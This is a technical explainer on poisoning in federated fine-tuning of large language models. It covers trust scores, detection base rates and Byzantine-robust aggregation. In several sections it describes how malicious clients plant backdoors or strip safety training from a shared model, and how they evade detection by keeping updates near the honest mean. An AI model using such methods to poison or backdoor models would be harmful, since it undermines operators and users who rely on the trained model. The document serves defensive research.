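# Trust scores for detecting poisoning clients in the federated fine-tuning of large language models

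## Federated fine-tuning and how a client can poison it

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a central server only its update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it to the clients, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, whose owners' photos and typed messages are useful for training but too sensitive to collect. Federated fine-tuning applies the same cycle to a large language model already pre-trained on public text. For example, a group of hospitals could adapt the model to clinical work for which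 no single hospital holds enough data.

Since the data never leave the client, the server cannot check them. A dishonest client can send an update that damages the shared model, weakens its safety training or plants a hidden behaviour in it. Researchers call all of these attacks poisoning. McMahan and colleagues mention clients that send corrupted updates but put them outside the scope of their paper. Researchers have since proposed several defences, including trust scores. A trust score is a number that the server gives a client or an update and then uses to weight or exclude it.

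### One round

Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of an instruction and a good response. *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework for the federated version, which later studies of poisoning have reused. In each round, the server sends the current global model to the available clients. Each client trains it for a few steps on its own pairs, computing the loss only on the response, and returns the result. The server then averages the results. In the paper's general-purpose experiment, 20 simulated clients held 20,000 examples between them. The server drew two clients at random in each of 200 rounds, and each trained for ten steps.

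The averaging rule, FedAvg, comes from McMahan and colleagues and weights each client by its amount of data:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} + \sum_{k \in S_t} p_k \, \Delta_k^{t}, \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{i \in S_t} n_i}$$

Here $\theta^t$ stands for the global model's parameters in round $t$, $S_t$ for the clients taking part, $n_k$ for the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $\Delta_k^t$ for its update, the difference between the parameters it ends up with and the ones it received. (McMahan and colleagues average the local models themselves. The weights add up to one, so the result is the same.)

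Llama2-7B, the model in several of these experiments, has 6,738 million parameters, and few clients could train and upload all of them every round. They train LoRA adapters instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave a pre-trained weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ untouched and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}, \quad r \ll \min(d, k)$$

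Training changes only $A$ and $B$. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model is at first identical to the original.

Llama2-7B's attention matrices measure 4,096 by 4,096, so an adapter of rank $r = 8$ holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers. Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos (2026) note in *FedLoVA* that, in practice, people attach adapters to the query and value projections, two of the matrices in each attention layer. With 32 layers, that makes 64 adapters and 4,194,304 numbers. Ye and colleagues report the same figure, 4.194 million or 0.06% of the model, for what a client trains and sends per round. At rank 32 the count rises to 16,777,216, the figure that Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give in *FedGraph*, a study of backdoor defences. In each round, the server has to base any conclusion about a client on a few million numbers of this kind.

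One wrinkle matters for poisoning. When the server averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, the product of the averages is not the average of the products. With two clients of equal weight the new adapter is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2),$$

and neither client ever trained the two middle terms. A poisoned $B$ therefore also multiplies the honest clients' $A$.

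### Who takes part

Federations differ a good deal in how well the server knows its clients. Some consist of a few organisations bound by an agreement. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites hospitals that train jointly on medical records and banks that train a fraud detector, though neither group trains a language model. A malicious client in such a federation is a known organisation under contract, and is perhaps most plausibly one whose systems someone else has broken into.

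Daly and colleagues describe two generations of the system that trains language models for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. In the older one, phones computed the updates. Training a Japanese language model took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round and 8.5 million in all. In the new one, which Google now uses in production, phones upload encrypted training data, and training runs entirely inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of server hardware whose code outsiders can inspect. Phones therefore no longer compute updates that they could forge, but they can still upload corrupted text. The largest keyboard model that Google has trained this way has 10 million parameters, about one seven-hundredth as many as Llama2-7B.

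Strangers have trained much larger models together. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports a live training run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model that anyone could join without registration or approval. Participants were paid in cryptocurrency tokens according to how useful their contributions were. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used the same mechanism to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. At least 70 different participants contributed, about 17 of them in an average round. *Agora* (2026) describes an open 40-day run of an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. No participant ever held the complete model, so the rounds differed from the one described above.

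All three open runs were pre-training on public text. Covenant-72B was also fine-tuned, but the team did this offline, after the open run. Most defences in this field assume that a few dozen clients at most are fine-tuning a model of several billion parameters on private data. So far, this setting appears more often in research than in documented deployments. *FlowerTune* (Gao et al., 2025), for example, compared 26 pre-trained models under federated instruction tuning in general language, finance, medicine and coding. Most poisoning experiments split public datasets among simulated clients, and their results apply to real federations only as far as the split resembles how data is divided among real institutions.

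### What the server sees

In the usual setting, the server receives each client's adapter matrices every round, can identify the account that sent them, and can run any test on the resulting model. It does not see the training data and cannot tell how many training steps a client took, if any. Each client also reports its own data count, $n_k$, which sets its weight in FedAvg, and the protocol does not check this number. If nine clients report 1,000 examples each and a tenth reports 9,000, the tenth gets half the total weight, whether or not it has that many examples.

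Chen and colleagues add that the server does not know how many clients the attacker has compromised or the attack's goal. Like nearly everyone in this literature, they assume that the server is honest.

Privacy measures can further limit what the server sees. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that FedAvg does not require the server to know where an update came from, so clients could send their updates through an anonymising network. This would protect users but prevent the server from keeping a record of any client's conduct. Secure aggregation hides even the individual updates, because the protocol shows the server only their sum.

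### The threat model

A threat model defines what the attacker can do, what it wants, and how much it controls and knows. Papers on federated poisoning differ on all of these, often without much comment, and a defence that works under one set of assumptions may fail under another.

**Data or model poisoning.** In data poisoning, the client follows the protocol but trains on corrupted data, so its update resembles an honest one in size and general pattern. In model poisoning, the client alters the update itself before sending it. Many experiments combine the two. For example, the malicious clients of Chen and colleagues train on poisoned examples and then scale up the resulting update by a factor of 1.2. Some protections work against only one kind of poisoning. Daly and colleagues mention OpenFL, a system from Intel that runs the clients' training inside sealed hardware so that the server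 can verify the code. This prevents a client from forging an update but not from training on poisoned data.

An attacker's crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. A server that tests the global model after each round will notice this damage, though not which client caused it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which in a language model can be an ordinary phrase or topic. Chen and colleagues tested five published backdoor methods on Llama2-7B-Chat under plain FedAvg, with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. When the goal was to make the model respond with negative sentiment, the attack success rate (the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted) was between 44% and 92% with the trigger and never exceeded about 3% without it, so an operator who tested only ordinary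 inputs would have seen little sign of the backdoor.

The third aim is to undo safety training, so that the model answers requests it used to refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful question-and-answer pairs is enough to do this, without a trigger or any tampering with the update. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, found serious damage when one client in five did it. The federation can also be doing the safety training itself. Ye and colleagues have clients supply the preference data (pairs of a better and a worse response) from which a model learns what to refuse. This aim is not always clearly distinct from a backdoor. When Chen and colleagues aimed their five backdoor methods at refusals, the attacks succeeded nearly as often without the trigger as with it.

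Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker holds fewer than half the clients, and Tao and colleagues test shares from 20% to 50%. To control 40% of the clients, an attacker would have to break into four hospitals in a group of ten, but would have needed 3.4 million phones in the older Gboard system. In an open run, where identities are easy to obtain, one person can register many clients (Sybil clients), so the share depends more on the attacker's resources than on how many people are dishonest.

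Random selection can produce rounds with a malicious majority even when most of the federation is honest. Suppose that 4 of the 20 clients in the experiment of Ye and colleagues were malicious. With two clients per round, the chance that both are malicious is 6 in 190, or about 3%, so the attacker would be expected to supply every update in about six of 200 rounds. A defence that relies on an honest majority would not have one in those rounds.

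Every client receives the global model, and an attacker who controls several clients can coordinate them. Most papers assume that the attacker cannot see honest clients' updates, though it can estimate them by training on its own clean data. An attacker in Covenant-72B would not have needed to estimate them, because participants posted their updates to storage that all the others could read. An adaptive attacker also knows which defence the server runs and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Only some published defences have been tested against adaptive attackers.

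### How one update captures an average

A plain average lets any single client set the result to any value, however many honest clients there are. Suppose ten clients of equal weight update one parameter, and nine honest clients each send +1. If the tenth also sends +1, the average is +1. If the tenth sends −19, the average is (9 − 19) / 10 = −1, and the parameter moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

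The obvious remedy is to limit the size of each update. Lidin and colleagues do this by rescaling each contribution relative to the median size, so that no single one dominates. With a cap at 1, the malicious client above can send nothing below −1 and the average is +0.8, so training slows slightly but still moves in the right direction.

Limiting the size of updates helps much less against a backdoor. In the example, the honest clients' updates opposed the malicious one because their data were relevant to that parameter. If no honest client's data contain the trigger, their updates have little effect on average on the behaviour attached to it, perhaps 0 in the sum above. One capped malicious client then moves the average by 0.1 per round unopposed. This is one reason to identify the malicious client and exclude its updates.

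### Why honest updates differ

That client is hard to find because honest updates also differ from one another. Real clients hold non-IID data, meaning that their data comes from different distributions. As McMahan and colleagues point out, the function $F_k$ that client $k$ minimises on its own data can then be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the function $f$ that the federation wants to minimise. The client's update follows $F_k$. If each client's data were a random sample from one common pool, the differences between updates would be sampling noise and would shrink as the clients' datasets grew. With non-IID data, larger datasets don't remove the differences. Since a hospital's patients or a bank's customers change slowly, the same client also tends to deviate in the same direction round after round.

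Ye and colleagues showed in a small experiment that honest clients' interests can diverge. They gave each of four clients 5,000 examples of a different kind, covering general instructions, mathematics, code and financial sentiment. The jointly trained model had the best average rank over the four tests. On the finance test, however, its F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) was 0.805, against 0.834 for the model that the finance client had trained alone. By that one test, the other three clients had done the model some harm, although none of them had attacked it.

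Updates also differ in size, since clients have different amounts of data and may train at different learning rates. What counts as a normal update can also vary with the time of day, because the mix of available clients changes. McMahan and colleagues note, for example, that phones owned by speakers of American English are likely to be charging, and so available for training, at different times from those owned by speakers of British English.

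Chen and colleagues found that honest updates in their experiments were scattered, while malicious ones resembled each other because they shared a goal. A search for outliers would then tend to pick an honest client. That mistake would harm some clients more than others. *Flow of Knowledge* (2025), a study of federated LoRA on highly non-IID medical text, found that joint training improved the weakest client's results. A clinic with unusual patients may have the most to gain from a federation, but its updates are among the likeliest to look like an attack.

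## What a trust score is and what it can establish

To weight or exclude a client, the server has to reduce the client's update from several million numbers to one. The score's designer must choose what to measure, what to compare it with, how many rounds to consider and how to use the result. Two systems' "trust scores" can differ in all four choices.

### Four choices

Many scores measure direction. The cosine similarity of two updates $u$ and $v$,

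$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Multiplying an update by 100 does not change its cosine, so a designer who relies on direction has to control size separately. Another option is to measure behaviour, by applying the update and testing the resulting model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *GuardFed*, combine the two approaches. They score each client by how far it deviates from a reference model on the server and by how unequally its model treats groups such as men and women.

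A trust score needs a reference to compare each client with. FLTrust, a defence covered in a later section, uses an update that the server computes on its own small, clean dataset, called the root dataset. Other scores compare a client with the other clients in the round or with its own past. Tao and colleagues use labelled examples of benign and malicious LoRA updates to train a small classifier before the federation starts, and the classifier then gives each client a probability of being malicious. Each reference relies on an assumption: that the root dataset covers what honest clients know, that most of the other clients are honest, that the client's past is clean, or that future attacks resemble the labelled ones.

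*FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) specifies all four choices in a defence for image classifiers. It compares the direction of a client's update with the running average of the client's earlier updates, and measures how far the update lies from the mean of all updates in the round. It also tracks how regularly the client takes part and how steady its response times are, so an erratic internet connection lowers a client's score even though it has nothing to do with poisoning. The combined score starts at 0.5, rises by 0.05 after a good round and falls by 0.15 after a suspicious one. The server gives full weight to clients that score at or above a threshold, reduces the weight of those between half the threshold and the threshold, and excludes those below that. With the threshold at 0.5, a client scoring 0.4 has a weight of 0.8 and a client scoring 0.2 is excluded.

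### Scores that are easy to confuse with it

A reputation is a trust score that carries evidence over from earlier rounds. The idea comes from online trade. *A Survey of Trust and Reputation Systems for Online Service Provision* describes how people rate each other after a transaction and others consult the combined ratings before dealing with them. In a federation, the server usually rates the clients. Beta reputation, for example, keeps a count of each client's good and bad rounds.

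An anomaly score measures only how unusual something is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) defined anomaly detection as treating whatever is unusual for a user or computer as suspect and worth investigating. Many trust scores are anomaly scores with a weight attached, but the server tends to act on them immediately, without investigating.

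Contribution scores are used to divide a reward among clients. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them from misbehaviour detection, which sorts clients into honest and malicious. The simplest contribution score, leave-one-out, is the model's performance with every client minus its performance without client $k$. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the improvement a client brings to each group of other clients it could join. Suppose two clinics hold the same records, and either one alone would raise accuracy by 10 points. Leave-one-out gives each clinic zero, because the other still supplies the same records, while the Shapley value gives each 5. A client can therefore score zero without having done anything wrong. A high score does not show that a client is honest either, since Pejo and colleagues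 built attacks in which a client inflates its own score while doing little harm to the model.

Some systems merge the two purposes. *Trust-Based Incentive Mechanisms in Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning Systems* (2026) defines a trust score as a weighted sum of measures such as model accuracy and data quality, and ties rewards to it. A client with poor data therefore looks less honest as well as less valuable. *FederatedTrust*, by Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023), uses the term differently, to rate a whole federated model on privacy, fairness and other qualities rather than individual clients.

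A server using Byzantine-robust aggregation doesn't need to keep any scores after it computes the global update. Krum, for instance, uses the update closest to its neighbours as the new global update, and the server never has to decide that any client is dishonest.

### Unusual, harmful or malicious

An update is unusual if it differs a lot from the reference, harmful if adding it makes the global model worse on some inputs, and malicious if the client meant it to do so. The server can calculate distances and test models, but it cannot measure what a client meant. In ordinary cases, an update can have one of these properties without the others.

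Suppose ten clinics fine-tune a model to summarise medical notes, nine writing in Spanish and one in Basque. The Basque clinic is honest and its update is useful, but the update differs from all the others. A score that compares clients with each other will rate the clinic low, while one that compares each client with its own past updates will rate it high, because its updates deviate in the same way every round. If the score uses a root dataset, the rating depends on whether that dataset includes Basque notes.

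Experiments on image and tabular data show the same effect. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Krum never selected an update from a client with photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, whether the client was honest or an attacker. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) trained small models on real hospital data and found that several robust rules reduced the influence of the most atypical hospital. This was the smallest hospital in the heart-disease data, a Swiss one with 30 training patients, but the largest in the skin-lesion data, with 53% of the images. Taking the median of each parameter cut that largest hospital's influence to about half of an equal share.

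An update's size is no better a guide. *FUSE* (2026) studies a type of federation that deliberately enlarges the updates of clients whose data the model handles badly, to serve them better. A test of size alone cannot distinguish this enlargement from an attacker's. Even the paper's own method, which also uses direction, rejected up to 9.7% of the honest updates that the enlargement was meant to help.

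Suppose a clinic's export script swaps two diagnosis codes. The clinic is honest, but its update is harmful. Malkani lists such label-mapping errors among the causes of corrupted updates, along with hardware faults and miscalibrated imaging equipment. An attacker could swap the same two codes on purpose. If the attacker started from the same model and trained on the same examples in the same order, its update would be identical to the honest clinic's, and any score that depends only on updates would be the same for both. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that, for attacks on general accuracy, a detector cannot distinguish deliberate corruption from an arbitrary system failure.

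A trust score can establish that an update is far from a given reference, or that it worsens the model on given inputs. Establishing malice requires other evidence, such as access logs from the clinic that sent the update. The server may want to reduce the weight of both a malicious update and one caused by a faulty export script, but the difference still matters because a clinic can fix the script once it is told about the fault. Its data are then as good as any other clinic's.

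An attacker is hardest to detect when its updates look average. *Dim-Krum* (2022), a study of backdoors in language tasks, relates the difficulty of detection to the ratio $|\Delta|/\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is the shift the attacker adds to a parameter and $\sigma$ is that parameter's standard deviation among clients. If $\sigma$ is 0.01, a shift of 0.05 is five standard deviations and stands out. Non-IID data increase $\sigma$, which makes the same shift harder to detect. If $\sigma$ rises to 0.05, the shift is one standard deviation, and about a third of honest clients lie at least that far from the mean if the values are normally distributed.

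Malkani tested an attack that keeps every parameter one standard deviation from the honest mean. On the heart-disease data, the attack barely changed the accuracy of the worst-served honest hospital when the server used a plain average, but lowered it by 9.5 points when the server took the median of each parameter as a defence. *RAB²-DEF* (2024) notes that performance tests do not reliably protect against a backdoor either. A reputation score makes the problem worse, because the attacker gains credit for every round in which it passes.

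### Detection rates and base rates

Two rates describe how well a score identifies malicious clients. The true positive rate, also called the detection rate or recall, is the share of malicious clients that the server flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags. A flagged client would care instead about precision, which is the share of flagged clients that are malicious.

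*On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning* (2021) gives an example with 12 malicious clients and 10 honest ones. A detector flags eight clients, five of them correctly. Its detection rate is 5/12, or 42%, its false positive rate is 3/10, and its precision is 5/8. Accuracy, the share of all clients that the detector classifies correctly, can mislead when attackers are rare. With 10 attackers among 1,000 clients, a detector that never flags anyone is 99% accurate.

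Precision depends on how common attackers are. If a share $\pi$ of clients is malicious, the detection rate is $T$ and the false positive rate is $F$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1 - \pi) F}.$$

Axelsson used this formula to show that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit the usefulness of intrusion detection. His introductory example is a 99% accurate test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Only about 1% of those who test positive are ill, because healthy people are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces far more false positives than there are true ones.

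The table applies the formula to a detector that catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 2% of honest clients.

| Attackers | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 clients | 2.85 | 0.14 | 95% |
| 10 of 100 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 10 of 10,000 | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |
| 10 of 100,000 | 9.5 | 1,999.8 | 0.5% |

The server can mostly trust a flag when 3 of 10 clients are attackers, but when 10 of 1,000 are, two out of three flagged clients are honest. To reach 90% precision in the larger federation, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.1%, which means wrongly flagging only about one of the 990 honest clients.

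Most experiments resemble the top of the table. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier work on attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. For federations of thousands of devices or more, they consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, because breaking into many phones is expensive. These limits assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts. An open training run may not do this, so its share of malicious clients could be much higher.

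The first row assumes an attack is already under way, so it does not apply to every small federation. If each of ten hospitals has a one in a hundred chance of having been broken into, a flag against any of them is correct 32% of the time, the same as among 1,000 phones. The server will rarely raise an alarm, but most of the alarms it does raise will be false.

Published results can look much better than they would in use. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) reports a recall of 0.899 and a precision of 0.848 on a standard dataset of small photographs, with 40% of clients malicious. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 11%. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same in a federation with 1% attackers, precision would fall to about 8%. The paper describes precision as less critical when honest clients are the majority, but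 the share of flagged clients who are honest rises as that majority grows.

The F1 scores that Younesi and colleagues present as evidence of detection quality more likely measure how well the trained model classified images. F1 combines precision and recall, and one of the reported scores is 0.958 for a run with no attack, in which there was no malicious client to find.

False positives also accumulate over rounds. If a detector's errors were independent from round to round, a detector with a 2% false positive rate would flag 98% of honest clients at least once in 200 rounds. Averaging each client's score over many rounds would fix this, but it would not help the Basque clinic, whose deviation is the same every round.

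### Excluding a client or reducing its weight

Researchers disagree about whether it is worse to miss an attacker or to flag an honest client. *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning* favours a detector with high recall, even if its precision is lower, because a missed attacker stays in the federation. *FedGT* (2023) argues that a low false alarm rate is crucial when clients' data differ, because the server would otherwise penalise data that are correct and unique.

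The answer depends on what each error costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged client is malicious. Let $L$ be the accuracy that the remaining clients lose if the server excludes an honest client, and $D$ the accuracy they lose if it keeps a malicious one instead of excluding it. Exclusion pays when $pD > (1 - p)L$, or

$$p > \frac{L}{L + D}.$$

Malkani's experiments allow a rough calculation, because he paired each attack with a run that left out the attacking hospital. In the four-hospital heart-disease federation under FedAvg, the other hospitals lost 1.9 points when the largest was absent and a further 15.7 on average when it attacked. Excluding it is then worthwhile once $p$ exceeds about 11%, so even a detector that is wrong two times out of three is worth acting on. Under the unweighted form of centred clipping, a robust rule that limits how far any one update can pull the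 result, the others lost 19.0 points when the hospital was absent and only 1.2 more when it attacked. The server would then need to be about 94% sure before excluding it, because when the aggregation rule already contains the damage, excluding a client mostly just loses its data.

This calculation covers only average accuracy among the clients that remain, and only attacks that reduce it. A backdoor could do far more harm than its effect on accuracy suggests. The calculation also leaves out the excluded hospital's patients. When Malkani left a hospital out of training and tested the resulting model on that hospital's own patients, accuracy fell by as much as 34.4 points on the heart-disease data and 42 on the skin images.

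Reducing a client's weight is a compromise between accepting and excluding it, and it limits the damage when a score is wrong. When Younesi and colleagues removed this option from their defence, accuracy on an image dataset with 30% of clients malicious fell from 85.1% to 76.7%. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) used FLTrust with ten clients that were fine-tuning a sketch classifier. With three of the ten malicious, the backdoor's attack success rate was 1.8%, compared with 21.9% under FedAvg. FLTrust also rescales the updates it accepts to a common size, so the trust scores may account for only part of this reduction.

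Reducing a client's weight probably protects the model less in a long training run. If no honest data counteract a backdoor, an attacker at half weight can still implant it, but needs roughly twice as many rounds. Halving the weight of the honest clinic that writes in Basque likewise makes the model learn Basque about half as fast, because no other client has data in that language.

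## Byzantine-robust aggregation, which limits harm without naming a culprit

A server can also change how it combines updates without trying to identify the dishonest clients. Byzantine-robust aggregation replaces FedAvg's average with a rule whose result stays near the honest clients' average, as long as there aren't too many malicious clients.

The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about computer systems with unreliable parts. In their allegory, Byzantine generals surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack, while traitors among them send different messages to different colleagues. Unless the generals can sign their messages, more than two thirds of them must be loyal to guarantee agreement. Computer scientists now call a component Byzantine if it may behave in any way, whether because of a bug, a hardware fault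 or an attacker. A federation with an honest server has an easier problem, because each client sends one update to one recipient, and an honest majority can be enough.

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to distributed training. They proved that a single attacker can choose the result under any fixed weighting of the clients, not just the plain average. Giving the attacker zero weight would prevent this but, as they note, the server would first have to know which client to exclude. A robust rule avoids the problem by making each client's influence depend on what the others sent.

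### How the rules work

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the values that the clients sent for that parameter and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values and averages the rest:

$$\text{TM}_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} \Delta_{(i),j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients in the round, $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server is designed to withstand, and $\Delta_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value for parameter $j$.

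The geometric median treats each update as one point and looks for the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\text{GM} = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y - \Delta_i \rVert$$

The ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances to the updates, so a distant update pulls harder on it than a near one. The geometric median minimises the sum of unsquared distances, so every update pulls equally hard regardless of distance. The server has to approximate the median iteratively because it has no closed-form solution.

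Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, selects one client's update. The obvious way to do this would be to take the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can defeat that together. One sends an extreme update, which shifts the average of all the updates, and the other sends the shifted average, which has the smallest total squared distance by definition. Krum therefore counts only an update's nearest neighbours:

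$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

$N_i$ contains the $n - f$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$, including $\Delta_i$ itself. The server uses the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ lowest-scoring updates. In Blanchard and colleagues' original version, $N_i$ has one fewer member and the rule needs $n > 2f + 2$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) introduced the version above, which needs only $n > 2f$.

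### An example with seven clients

Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, and two attackers both send 10. The average is 3.57, while the median is 1.1, close to the honest average of 1.0. If the attackers send 1.2 instead, the median is still 1.1, and the server has not identified anyone in either case.

| Rule | Attackers send 10 | Attackers send 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
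| Average | 3.57 | 1.06 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean ($f = 2$) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Geometric median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Multi-Krum ($m = 5$) | 1.0 | 1.14 |

For a single parameter, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median. The robust rules do much better than the average when the attackers exaggerate, but when the attackers send a value that an honest client also sent, the average is closer to 1.0 than the result of any robust rule.

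### What the guarantee promises

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave the definition of robustness that most later theory uses. A rule $R$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ updates and every set $S$ of $n - f$ of them,

$$\lVert R(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n) - \bar{\Delta}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert \Delta_i - \bar{\Delta}_S \rVert^2,$$

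where $\bar{\Delta}_S$ is the average over $S$. If $S$ contains the honest clients, the squared distance between the result and the honest average is at most $\kappa$ times the honest variance. The inequality has to hold for every $S$ because the server does not know which clients are honest. A smaller $\kappa$ is better, and no finite $\kappa$ works for the plain average.

The table gives each rule's proven $\kappa$, its value for seven clients with two attackers, and how the server's work grows with $n$ and the number of parameters $d$.

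| Rule | Proven $\kappa$ | $n = 7$, $f = 2$ | Server's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 6.7 | $dn \log n$ |
| Krum | $6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 10 | $dn^2$ |
| Median | $4\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 11.1 | $dn$ |
| Geometric median | $4\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 11.1 | $dn$ per step |

In the example, the honest variance is 0.02, so the median is guaranteed to lie within $\sqrt{11.1 \times 0.02} \approx 0.47$ of the honest average. Its actual error was 0.1.

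Practitioners had long preferred Multi-Krum to Krum, but Multi-Krum had no such guarantee until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. For seven clients and two attackers, their bound is about 7.1 when the server averages five updates. They also lowered Krum's bound slightly, to 9.7.

### Why most clients must be honest

Suppose five of ten clients send 0, the other five send 1, and the server wants to withstand five attackers. The values from the honest clients have zero variance whichever group is honest, so the definition requires the result to be exactly 0 if the first group is honest and exactly 1 if the second is. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it cannot meet both requirements. The same contradiction arises whenever half or more of the clients may be malicious.

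An honest majority does not remove the error completely. Suppose eight clients send 0, two send 1, and $f = 2$. The eight may be exactly the honest clients, so the rule has to return 0. But the two attackers may also be among the eight, and the clients that sent 1 may be honest clients with unusual data. The honest average is then 0.25 and the honest variance 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance. Allouah and colleagues use this argument to prove that every rule has

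$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n - 2f}.$$

With ten clients this minimum is 0.125 for one attacker, 0.33 for two and 2 for four.

### Why more training does not remove the error

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a similar limit for the trained model. For example, ten clinics might jointly fit one parameter $x$, each with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - a)^2$, where $a$ is the value that suits its own data. Eight clinics have $a = 0$ and two have $a = 5$. The best shared value is 1 if all ten are honest, but 0 if the two are attackers who only pretend to have such data. The server receives the same updates in every round in both cases, so it ends with the same model, which must be at least 0.5 from the best value in one of them.

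In general, for any training algorithm there are federations in which

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat{\theta}) \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\delta \zeta^2}{4}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the honest clients' average loss, $\hat\theta$ the final model, $\delta$ the malicious share and $\zeta^2$ a limit on how much the honest clients' gradients vary. The gradient is zero at the best model, so a positive value means training has not reached it. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound. With IID data, however, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) showed that the error under the median or the trimmed mean shrinks as each client's dataset grows.

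A fixed limit $\zeta^2$ is unrealistic even for simple problems. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with two honest clients whose gradients are $\theta$ and 0, so their disagreement grows without limit as $\theta$ grows. They therefore let the variance of honest gradients be as large as $G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H \rVert^2$, and proved that no algorithm can then give a guarantee once the malicious share reaches

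$$\frac{1}{2 + B^2}.$$

In the two-client example, $B = 1$, which lowers the limit from a half to a third. In an experiment that trained a classifier of handwritten digits, each of the ten honest clients held images of a single digit. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all failed when more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

This limit is exact for the hardest problems that fit the assumption, but a particular problem can be easier. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) tracks how honest clients' disagreement changes during training, and derives an error bound for regression that holds for any malicious share below half. However, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) constructs a rule that satisfies the definition of robustness for a given $\kappa$ but still makes training minimise a function other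 than the honest clients' average loss. Protecting privacy makes the problem harder. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves a lower bound for systems that also add noise to hide each client's whole dataset, and collecting more examples per client does not reduce that bound.

Karimireddy and colleagues offer a way around their own result. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, all the honest gradients shrink to zero at the same point, and attacks stand out more as training goes on. They prove that training then reaches the optimum if the share of malicious clients is small enough. A large language model could plausibly fit both Spanish and Basque clinical notes, but it could not fit the data of two clinics that want different summaries of identical notes.

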